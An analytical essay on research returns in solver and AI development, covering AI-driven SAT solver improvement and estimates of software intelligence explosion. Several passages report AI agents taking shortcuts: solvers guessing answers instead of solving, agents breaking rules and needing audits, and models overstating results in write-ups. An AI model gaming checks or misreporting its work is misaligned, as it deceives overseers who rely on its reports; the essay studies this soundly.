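*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make training look much more efficient than it is, because researchers usually leave out the computing that went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with only 3 percent of its training computing. Distillation can help a follower catch up with little computing, but a developer who wants to build the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

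### Post-training and running costs

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han don't cover post-training, which has become a major source of progress. Developers rarely publish how much computing post-training takes, so Ho found no reliable yearly rate of progress for it. One estimate in the essay is that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the training computing. Part of that gain comes from using more computing for each answer.

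Forethought expects the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to depend on scale, because this training rewards correct answers, and a model that almost never finds one has little to learn from. No experiment like the one with LSTMs and Transformers has tested this.

The feedback condition depends on the cost of running finished models, which has also fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and including only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this gain. If so, small models become cheaper for a given quality mainly because the large models used to train them keep improving.

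## Solvers improved by AI

People did most of the research behind the records so far. Since about 2024, language models have begun to do some of this research for solvers, either by changing parts of existing programs or by writing new ones.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of AI improving a solver. The team, based mostly at NVIDIA, built SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly revise a complete SAT solver. It was inspired by Google's AlphaEvolve, which worked on single files of up to a few hundred lines, but it works on tens of thousands of lines spread over hundreds of files.

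### The SATLUTION loop

SATLUTION uses two Claude models inside Cursor, a code editor with AI agents. One model plans changes and the other writes the code. Each cycle goes like this:

1. **Plan.** The planning model goes through the results and failures of earlier cycles, then proposes a change and writes down why it should help. It might propose a new rule for when to restart the search, for example.
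2. **Edit the code.** The coding model makes the change and fixes any errors that stop the program from compiling.
3. **Check correctness.** The new version first runs on 115 very easy formulas, which exposes crashes and obvious mistakes. It then runs on harder formulas with known answers. If it reports a solution, a program plugs the values into the formula. If it reports that no solution exists, an independent checker goes through its proof.
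4. **Test on 400 instances.** The version runs on the full set from the 2024 SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The cluster has 800 processor nodes, so it can test two versions at once, with one instance on each node.
5. **Keep or discard.** A version that beats the current best replaces it. If it fails, the system records the reason as a new rule, so that later cycles avoid the same mistake.

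The test in step 4 takes at most about 83 minutes on the cluster. A single processor core could need 23 days.

Before the main run, the team ran 20 cycles without its written rules. Seven cycles failed, and another eight produced much slower solvers. Some versions tried to predict whether a formula had a solution instead of solving it. The main run used the rules for 70 cycles. In that run, 15 versions crashed on some instances or failed the correctness checks, and nine were much slower. The share of bad versions fell from three quarters to about one third.

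### Results on the 2025 competition set

SATLUTION used only solvers and instances from 2024. After the 2025 competition, the team ran its best versions and the top two entrants on that year's 400 instances.

| Solver | Solved in the official competition | Solved in the team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION versions | not entered | 347, 345 and 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 327 | 334 |
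| Standard Kissat (second) | 321 | 331 |

The best version from SATLUTION left 53 instances unsolved, 23 percent fewer than the 69 left by standard Kissat. Between 2008 and 2022, competition winners gained an average of 6.5 instances a year on the 2022 set. At that rate, a lead of 16 instances would take about two and a half years, though the comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty.

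The two competition entrants solved 7 and 10 more instances on the team's machines than in the official contest, so counts from the two settings aren't comparable. The team's own test avoids this problem because every solver ran on the same hardware.

Selection is a more serious concern. The main run produced dozens of versions, and if the team picked the top three by their results on the 2025 set, part of their lead is luck. A better test would be to submit one version before anyone knows the instances, as competition entrants must. Still, all three versions beat the winner by at least ten instances, a margin that luck alone is unlikely to explain.

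### Progress over 70 cycles

Yu and colleagues also plotted the average running time, measured by PAR-2, on the 2024 instances after each cycle. It fell quickly in the first 5 to 10 cycles, when the system made obvious improvements such as combining the strengths of its starting solvers, and more slowly after that. By about cycle 50 SATLUTION was ahead of AE-Kissat-MAB on these instances, and by cycle 70 it was clearly ahead of every solver in the comparison.

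The conditions changed partway through, which complicates reading this as a standard case of diminishing returns. For the first 33 cycles, the team withheld the PAR-2 score from the models to keep them from optimising for the contest's scoring formula. The main feedback was the number of instances solved, and the system improved mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. Once it received PAR-2 scores and more detailed timing data, it concentrated on solving satisfiable formulas faster.

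Human guidance also increased in the later stages. The last 40 or so cycles would probably have brought less improvement without it, so the curve may understate how quickly returns would diminish for the models alone. Another limitation is that the curve measures performance on the instances that guided the changes. The 2025 results show that much of the improvement carried over to other instances, but not whether late gains carried over as well as early ones.

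The run took weeks and cost less than $20,000. The language models accounted for about $1,900, and roughly 90,000 hours of processor time would have cost $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices. Testing solvers therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the cost. Yu and colleagues compare the total with the several person-months that experts would need, but they leave out the time they spent building and guiding the system.

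### What people supplied

SATLUTION started with five of the strongest solvers from the 2024 competition, including the winner, a version of Kissat. These programs already contained clause learning, watched literals and nearly three decades of later improvements. The team also supplied the following:

- **Rules.** They explained basic solving techniques to the models and banned shortcuts, such as code written for one particular instance.
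- **Checkers and test software.** The team wrote the correctness checks and the program that distributed tests over the cluster. Before it added the checks, a faulty version could waste an hour and a half of testing.
- **Benchmarks.** The competition's organisers and entrants had collected the 400 instances.
- **Strategy.** The appendix reports that the system often struggled when it ran without human help. The models were good at specific programming tasks but knew too little about SAT solving to come up with good ideas, so people directed the high-level strategy in the later stages.

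The word "autonomous" in the paper's title is too strong, because people decided what counted as success and some of what to try. The models wrote the solver code, about 12,800 lines of changes.

### Language models behind the 2025 winner

Yu and colleagues present their result as a victory over the "human-designed winners" of the 2025 competition, but that description is wrong for the winner AE-Kissat-MAB. Its entry in *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) is *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), whose full title also mentions large language models. The official results list the entry's seven authors as the winning team. Yu and colleagues themselves call AE-Kissat-MAB an "evolved solver" in one passage.

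Ding and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. They started with a version of Kissat that has several rules for choosing which variable to guess next. At each restart, it picks a rule using a *multi-armed bandit*, a method for dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. The models mainly rewrote the function that picks the rule.

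Codel and colleagues report official PAR-2 scores of 2,265 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 2,423 for standard Kissat, a difference of about 7 percent. On satisfiable instances alone, AE-Kissat-MAB's score was about half that of standard Kissat (716 compared with 1,397), but it solved four fewer unsatisfiable instances. These figures don't isolate what the language models contributed, because standard Kissat lacks the bandit that AE-Kissat-MAB started with.

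SATLUTION led the winner by 13 instances, but language models helped write both solvers. Its lead of 16 over standard Kissat is therefore the better estimate of how far it surpassed conventional development.

Under the SAT Competition's 2026 rules, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete in their own sub-tracks and can't win the regular prizes, so a list of regular prizewinners no longer shows the best solvers overall.

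### Systems that change only part of a solver

Earlier systems gave language models much less freedom. *AutoSAT*, by Sun, Ye and colleagues, kept the structure of a CDCL solver fixed and let a model rewrite only a few heuristics, such as the rules for restarting and choosing variables. AutoSAT beat MiniSat and its tuned variants on 12 of 19 datasets, but it beat Kissat and its tuned variants on only four. MiniSat is much older than Kissat, so a model could add more known improvements to it.

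*Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, which some of the same researchers built next. They divided a solver into modules that a language model could change more easily, improved the prompts automatically, and used evolutionary search to find better candidate programs. AutoModSAT performed 50 percent better than the solver it started from and 30 percent better than leading solvers. It was tuned to particular datasets, so these figures can't be compared directly with SATLUTION's results on a mixed competition set.

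An even more limited approach is to change only the solver's settings. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to cvc5, an established SMT solver. SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to formulas that contain numbers and other kinds of data. AI agents studied the documentation, the source code and records of earlier experiments, then proposed changes to the settings, and a separate program measured each proposal.

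Wang and colleagues used AI agents to tune cvc5 separately for 13 divisions of the annual SMT competition, then tested it on problems the agents had not used. With a limit of 24 seconds per problem, the tuned solver solved an average of 7.8 percent more problems from the 2026 competition and 6.8 percent more from 2025. It improved in ten divisions on the 2026 problems and eight on the 2025 problems. These gains are modest, but cvc5 was already a mature solver, and the tuning did not change its code.

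All these systems risk improving a solver only on formulas like those used for tuning. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) concludes that solvers optimised by language models remain vulnerable to overfitting and can become less general. SATLUTION's test on instances from a later year is useful partly because it addresses this risk.

### Solvers written from scratch

*AutoSAT* calls it impractical for language models to write a complete CDCL solver from scratch, because modern solvers are so complex. By 2026, agents could write working solvers, though usually with narrower goals or help from existing components. In one case study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the code for an SMT solver that used an existing SAT solver for the underlying search. The person in charge had pointed the model to a published algorithm.

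In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) went further by asking for hundreds of new SAT solvers, each for only one type of problem. They used 189 families of formulas from more than 20 years of competitions. For each family, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received 80 percent of the instances and had two hours of working time to write a specialised solver. Green and colleagues tested the result on the other 20 percent. They repeated this for three proof formats and used the training instances to choose the best solver.

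One family of problems is about whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard with no two in the same row. A general solver receives such a problem as a long list of clauses and may search for a very long time. The specialized solver detects the rook problem from the clauses, counts the rows and proves that there are too few.

Green and colleagues compared the specialists with the overall winners of the last four SAT Competitions. For each family, they used the winner that had done best on the training instances.

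| | Without checking answers | Including time to check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in PAR-2 | 12 times | 5 times |
| Families with an improvement of at least 100 times | 27% | 14% |

The specialist solvers won on 64 percent of the families. Including proof checking removed more than half of the average gain, because a short search can produce a proof that takes a long time to verify. In one family, the specialist went from 917 times better than the general solver to 3.6 times worse once checking was included.

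A specialist cost an average of $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. The agent accounted for 91 percent of the cost, while in SATLUTION the language models accounted for less than a fifth. The difference comes largely from testing. A specialist needs to run only on its own family of instances, for up to 600 seconds each, while every version of SATLUTION ran on 400 varied instances for up to 5,000 seconds each.

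These speedups don't amount to a fivefold improvement in SAT solving as a whole. Most specialists quickly stop without solving formulas from other families. One did 10,000 times worse than the general solvers because its test set included a formula with renamed variables, which the agent had not seen in training. In simulations, specialists became the best choice for most families only when a user had more than about 2,000 instances to solve. Green and colleagues also tried specialists inside five real systems, but the specialists beat the existing tools on new problems in only two.

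However, specialized solvers can be combined. Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from over a hundred prototypes won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since they list satsuma-iter+kissat as that year's overall winner.

Coding agents are much weaker when they have to write a single program that handles a complex problem in general. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents in November 2026, including Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were the travelling salesman problem, a factory scheduling problem in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and three industrial problems from an operations research contest. The agents either improved an existing solver or started without one.

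Starting from scratch, the agents beat the human-designed programs on factory scheduling. They fell far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem and on the industrial problems from 2018 and 2022. They did better when they started from a good solver, and in several areas their improvements also worked on new instances.

The agents also improved EAX, a leading program that finds short travelling salesman tours by combining parts of good tours into better ones. Their version beat the original, but people could gain at least as much by changing a simple parameter, so comparing it only with the original would overstate the value of the agents' work.

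### Known techniques and new ones

Green and colleagues used language models to classify the strategies in 567 of their specialists, which total almost 500,000 lines of code. They found at least forty strategies but concluded that the specialists did not win by using new algorithms. About 58 percent used CDCL, usually with another strategy. About 61 percent built a solution or a proof directly from the structure of the problem, as the rook solver does. Almost all of them also used low-level programming tricks, such as reserving memory in advance.

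SATLUTION's improvements were mostly of the same type. One concerns *vivification*, an established technique that shortens clauses by testing whether some of their literals are unnecessary. Shorter clauses help prove that a formula has no solution, but the extra work can slow the search for a solution if one exists. SATLUTION added a bandit that adjusts the effort spent on vivification during the search. It also adopted symmetry breaking, which one of its starting solvers already used, and stored the watched literals in less memory.

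The particular combinations may well be new, and Yu and colleagues describe some of them as going beyond traditional human-designed heuristics. But nobody knows which changes mattered most, because the team did not test them separately. The changes had become too entangled in the code.

CPLEX's developers showed in 1998, by drawing on a backlog of published ideas, that recombining known techniques can bring large gains. An AI system that can search decades of papers and test every promising combination with little effort could repeat this in many fields. The supply of unused ideas is limited, though, unless people or AI systems keep adding new ones.

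The AI-written solvers in these studies run much faster but rely mostly on known ideas. AI systems have invented new algorithms elsewhere, such as the October 2026 methods for integer multiplication and the Fourier transform, but these don't yet make any program faster.

### A test of invention in AI training

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a useful training method. The models had to improve the training of an AI system without knowing about a method that people had recently found. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

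GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the specialised SAT solvers for $37 each, and they often beat programs that experts had improved for decades. At a far higher cost, the same model recovered less than a sixth of the gain from a single new training method. This suggests that a model's success in improving solvers is a poor guide to its success in AI research.

However, the contrast doesn't show that the model can't invent, because the two tasks differ in several ways. Green and colleagues accepted any improvement on a narrow family of problems, while Epoch AI used one particular human success as its standard. That human method probably attracted attention because it worked unusually well, and many human teams given the same task might also have failed to match it. None of these solver studies ran a comparable test, which would be to give a model only the techniques known in 1995 and see whether it came up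 with clause learning.

Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but neither fully solved it. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are better evidence of how well they can apply a known idea than of whether they can invent one. This problem will affect any repetition of the test, because newer models are usually trained on more recent publications.

### Why solvers are an unusually good target

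Green and colleagues list three conditions that make a task suitable for their approach: it has different types of input to specialise in, success is measurable, and a program can efficiently check the results. SAT solving meets all three. Because separate programs check every solution and every proof, nobody has to trust or even understand the AI-written code.

Such checks are important because agents take shortcuts. Without its written rules, SATLUTION produced solvers that guessed answers. Green and colleagues revised their instructions to prevent cheating, then audited every agent run, and still had to repeat seven that broke the rules. An incorrect SAT solver fails its checks immediately, but no comparable automated check could have rejected the exaggerated write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment.

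Even in SAT solving, the checks cover only whether an answer is correct. Running times depend on the computer and the choice of instances. But a test on 400 instances gives a useful measurement and costs at most about $83 at the cloud prices Yu and colleagues use, so it is affordable to try dozens of changes and discard those that don't help.

Karpathy's nanochat showed that a small training experiment need not cost more than that. But a small experiment may not show which method works best in a large model. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with the computing budget. An AI system that tested only small models could therefore discard an idea that would be very valuable at full scale. SATLUTION did not have this problem because it could test each version on instances as large as those in the competition.

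Success is also harder to define for a general AI model. A model's loss on a fixed text is precise, but it doesn't measure how well the model does research. Benchmark scores may be closer to what developers want, but they are easier to inflate.

Some parts of AI research resemble solver development. For example, anyone can time an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun. When an agent rewrites GPU code, a test can check that the results still match and measure the speed. SATLUTION's results are most relevant to this kind of work, and least relevant to choosing which new training method to try in an expensive large-scale run.

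## What the cases say about returns to research effort

Better methods and faster computers have both brought large gains in most of the cases so far. The table gives the measurements that best separate their contributions in each case.

| Case | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Steady or sudden | Slower lately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 2003–2019 | 49 more instances out of 200 | 51 more | Jumps every few years | Yes, on most instance sets |
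| LP | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | Long burst after a 1984 idea | Yes, after 2004 |
| LP | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | Standstill from 2004 to about 2015 | Partial recovery since |
| MILP | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | Fairly steady after a jump in 1998 | Yes, since about 2017 |
| Chess, 1995 level of play | 1995–2016 | well over 1,000× | 50× | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chess, recent level of play | 2013–2021 | 8× | 32× | Many small steps, one jump in 2020 | No clear sign |
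| Factoring (one step of a related problem) | 2016–2019 | none (same processors) | 2.9× | Small steps between rare new methods | Unclear |
| Polynomial-time problems (n = 1 million) | up to 2019 | larger than the algorithmic gain in 70% of families | median 15% a year | Few, large jumps | Fewer improvements after the 1970s, until 2026 |
| Language model training | 2012–2023 | not part of the measure | about 3× a year | Disputed | No clear sign |
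| SAT solver improved by AI | 2025 | none (same computers) | 16 more instances out of 400 than standard Kissat | Fast for 5 to 10 cycles, then slower | Yes, within the run |

Progress has slowed in several of the older fields, but that doesn't prove that the same research effort now produces less, because the number of researchers may also have stopped growing.

Fast progress does not prove that research brings high returns, because it can also come from fast growth in research effort. Language model training became more efficient about nine times as fast as LP algorithms did after 2001. But the staff of leading AI companies has more than doubled each year recently, while the number of people publishing on LP grew by only about 7 percent a year. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives about 1.2 for language models and 1.5 for LP. This ratio is the simplest estimate of r, the returns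 to research effort. Progress would accelerate with r above 1 if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers and research needed nothing else.

### Stockfish, the case with the best data

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 study is the main source of estimates of r for solvers. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of efficiency, converted from Elo. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the distributed system where developers test proposed changes. They fitted the Jones law to both series, adding random variation that allowed for occasional jumps like the one in 2020.

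| Quantity | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (how fast improvements get harder) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ (how well simultaneous effort adds up) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate is below the threshold of 1, but only by a little more than one standard error, so r could well be above 1.

Even if returns to research effort are too low to sustain a constant pace, progress would slow only gradually. Under full feedback, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β − λ at 0.084, that is about 6% longer each time. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take about 20 months, and all ten would take a little over 13 years instead of ten.

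This is a thought experiment, because Stockfish doesn't speed up its own testing. Test games have fixed time limits, so a more efficient engine doesn't finish more of them in a day.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of testing (23 percent) gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This method is reliable only once efficiency has settled at the pace that the growth in effort can sustain. If the number of tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved for years as its developers worked through the remaining ideas, but dividing by zero growth in effort would have made r infinite.

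According to the fitted law, 23 percent more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so its growth rate should have been falling, though slowly, because λ is small. When the growth rate is close to its long-run value, the remaining gap shrinks by only about 9 percent a year, so 11 years of data are too few to estimate returns by simply dividing efficiency growth by testing growth.

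The fitted value of r is also uncertain, because it depends on how many Elo points a doubling of computing is worth, which isn't known precisely. The value of r rises in proportion to the efficiency gains measured in doublings. The conversion used here puts a doubling at 99 Elo, but the older rule of thumb of 50 to 70 Elo would raise r to between 1.2 and 1.6. Direct matches between versions don't resolve this uncertainty. The formula overstates the gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, and correcting the whole series by that error lowers r to about 0.65. But it understates the gain from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17, and the same kind of correction then raises r to about 2.

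Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas cause both the testing and the progress. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this, and they warn that it could bias the result in either direction.

Still, Stockfish passes a basic check that the much better-known case of US productivity fails. If more effort speeds up progress, a model that includes effort should fit the data clearly better than one that ignores it. For Stockfish it does, with a p-value of 0.004, though it did only slightly better on the most recent fifth of the data. Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on the whole US economy, using data from an influential study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated r at about 0.25, but the p-value was 0.13, too high to show that the measured research effort had any effect.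 The number of researchers and productivity had risen almost in step, so 66 years of data carried about as much information on their separate effects as three independent years would have.

### Four estimates from one data point each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications. The table's growth rates for the number of authors follow from the doubling times and the simple estimates.

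| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Yearly growth in authors | r by simple division | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 46% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 64% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

A single rate of progress can't determine the three unknowns in the Jones law, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their starting range for r was about 0.03 to 37.5, and one data point per field narrowed it to the ranges above.

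Much of that narrowing comes from the assumptions. The method needs a guess about how fast a field was progressing at the start, which Erdil and colleagues derived from growth in the number of authors. If the field progressed much more slowly than this guess, the method tends to attribute the difference to diminishing returns and estimate a lower r. They describe the results as tentative because they can't check whether the model fits with only one data point.

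The medians also stay fairly close to the simple estimates, which were badly wrong for Stockfish. Finding that error took hundreds of measurements, and a similar one could go unnoticed in these fields. Nobody knows whether these fields have the same problem, but correcting an error of that size would leave SAT at about 1.4 and put the other three at 0.5 or 0.6, which would reverse the conclusion for those three.

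A value above 1 doesn't always mean acceleration, either. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning measure the computing or practice needed to train a system, not the computing needed to run one. Epoch AI, where the authors worked, put more weight on Stockfish than on the other four fields. It concluded that the evidence is consistent with a software-only explosion but doesn't strongly support one.

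### Recalculating the SAT estimate

SAT has by far the highest r in the table, and the only 90 percent range entirely above 1. This estimate rests on one claim in the abstract of the time-leap paper, that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. Erdil and colleagues used Moore's law to assume that hardware speed doubles every two years, and therefore assigned the same pace to SAT solvers.

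The time-leap experiment can't support that step, because it counted solved instances and didn't measure a speedup. Also, if computer speed had doubled every two years, the 2019 computer would have been about 1,000 times faster than the one from 1999. When Koch and colleagues ran unchanged code on machines from roughly those years, the newer one was only about 20 times faster. If SAT algorithms had matched that gain, they would have doubled in speed every 4.6 years.

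The next table repeats the simple division with other doubling times, keeping the growth in authors at 8.3 percent a year.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2 years | 4.2 |
| Grace's reused competition instances, 2007–2011 | 3.2 years | 2.6 |
| Hardware gain measured by Koch and colleagues | 4.6 years | 1.8 |
| Grace's headline estimate, fast end | 5 years | 1.7 |
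| Threshold | 8.3 years | 1.0 |
| Grace's headline estimate, slow end | 14 years | 0.6 |

Most of these values are still above 1, but all the alternatives are well below 4.2. Grace's rates are probably too low because they leave out instances that went from unsolved to solved, but the Stockfish result suggests that simple division can overestimate r.

Counting authors adds at least as much uncertainty. People who publish on SAT include theorists and engineers who only use solvers, while a few small groups wrote most of the recent winning solvers. In LP, much of the progress came from developers at companies such as CPLEX and Gurobi, and a count of papers may miss most of their work. The count also depends on how the topic is defined. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only papers that also involved deep learning, a small field in 2012 that then grew very fast. A count of all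 computer vision researchers would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

The choice of period can matter even more. If the number of LP authors had grown by 7 percent a year throughout, r would be about 7 based on Bixby's tests from 1988 to 2004, near zero for the standstill that followed, and about 2 for the recovery after 2015. An r of 1.1 for LP is therefore an average over very different periods, and a forecaster can't know which one AI research will resemble.

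### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to use such figures to estimate the returns to AI research. They define r as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. In the long run, r matches the ratio of growth rates.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
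| Start with computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add improvements after training and faster running | up to twice as high |
| Add new capabilities | about 1 to 4 |
| Hold hardware fixed | about 0.5 to 2 |

Eth and Davidson considered computer vision more relevant to leading AI systems than chess, SAT or LP. But the estimate for computer vision has only one data point and depends on the period and method used. Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet gave a doubling time of 16 months, rather than the nine months used here. With the same growth in authors, the slower rate would reduce the simple estimate from 1.5 to about 0.8.

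As a cross-check, Eth and Davidson used Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms. The median improvement was 28 percent a year for inputs of a billion items, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. The median falls to 15 percent for a million items, which makes r about 2, and to 6 percent for a thousand, which makes r about 0.9. These figures measure improvements in worst-case bounds, and some of the improvements never reached working software.

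**Improvements after training.** Developers can make a trained model more useful through fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, and they can make it produce text faster. Eth and Davidson argue that these gains multiply those from better training methods and might as much as double r.

Post-training also took people's work, so a forecaster who adds its gains but leaves out the growth in the number of people working on it will overestimate r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more generally that leaving adjacent fields out of the count distorts r unless their workforce grew at the same rate. Gains may also overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts of a Transformer at once.

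**New capabilities.** A developer can use more efficient training to build a better model instead of a cheaper one. Eth and Davidson count a capability improvement as one doubling of software if it increases useful thinking as much as doubling the number of copies would. They suggest counting these improvements might raise r by another factor of two.

Nobody has a reliable way to make that conversion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to the assumption that quantity can always replace quality, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some research problems are beyond weaker researchers, a better AI model could be worth far more than any number of extra copies of a weaker one,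 and those copies could be worth much less than this assumption suggests.

All the historical progress took place while computers were improving. Eth and Davidson give two reasons to expect lower returns with fixed hardware. Researchers could not keep increasing the number of experiments they run, and they would lose the easy improvements that become available when models reach a new size. Other factors might limit the loss, such as software improvements that reduce the computing each experiment needs. On balance, they halve their range for returns, to between 0.5 and 2.

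The size of this cut is a judgement, but later experiments support it. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, efficiency doubled 14.4 times for growing budgets and 7.3 times for a fixed budget, about half as many. This comparison covers only the advantage of larger training runs, so a shortage of computing for experiments could lower r further.

Each adjustment is at least as large as the distance between the starting estimate and the threshold. The final range therefore reflects Eth and Davidson's judgement more than the original data. They also expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits, but don't know how soon that would begin to matter.

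### Newer estimates for AI

Later work measures AI research more directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses an r of 1.2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and Tadepalli have since added their own estimates.

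| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | language models | 1.0 | none given |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of effort and progress are very imperfect. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that many of its other inputs were crude guesses, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. Half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses by five AI lab employees.

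The feedback condition depends on how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do, and Tadepalli comes closest to measuring this. He combined four estimates of efficiency growth and divided the result by the growth in research staff at leading AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. The four estimates give very different values of r when used separately.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | r |
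|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed science test score, without hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Only those training improvements that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

The figure in the last row is probably too low even for a fixed stock of computers, because it leaves out all the benefit of switching to Transformers, some of which also appears in small models. The first row measures the right quantity, but it covers only a few open models from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022. In Tadepalli's simulations, r was above 1 in 56 percent of cases. That share depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and he stresses that it isn't a forecast.

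Cunningham and colleagues count computing as part of research effort and weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on computing, and staff grows by 20 percent and computing by 50 percent, effort grows by 40 percent. They assume that staff, computing for experiments and training efficiency all tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. The estimates of efficiency growth they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for training and post-training together, which would put r between 0.4 and 2.1.

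The estimate leaves out the computing used to run AI models as research assistants, because its share of spending is unknown and was probably small. That share has since grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistants had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than the estimate assumes, r would be lower unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

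An r of 1 also means something different in this calculation than in a count of authors, because here it describes what happens when staff and computing grow together. If the stock of computers were fixed, only the AI labour could keep growing.

The newer central estimates are fairly close, ranging from 1.0 to 1.9, but this is weak confirmation because they share much of their data. Several divide an efficiency gain of about threefold a year by staff growth of two- to threefold a year, which gives a ratio close to 1.

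They may also be wrong for the same reason that simple division failed for Stockfish. Research staff has grown exceptionally fast since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and efficiency growth may not yet have caught up. If so, r would be higher than the ratio suggests. It would be lower if today's progress comes mainly from easy improvements in a young field.

More of the same data would not settle this, because staff, computing and efficiency have all risen together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing research teams receive, possibly using AI labour in place of people to make the experiment cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and both.

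## Where complexity theory sets limits

Estimates of r extrapolate from past progress, so they can't rule out a sudden stop or leap. Complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem requires, could offer firmer limits. A *lower bound* is a proof that every method of a certain type needs at least a given number of steps. Such proofs are rare, and many of the limits people cite are conjectures. One of the most widely used conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026.

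### P versus NP

P is the set of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The question in the SAT example, whether the shop can fill its Saturday shift, is in NP because checking a roster takes one pass through the clauses. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P.

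SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would provide one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT, in which no clause has more than three literals, is also NP-complete. If no clause has more than two literals, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

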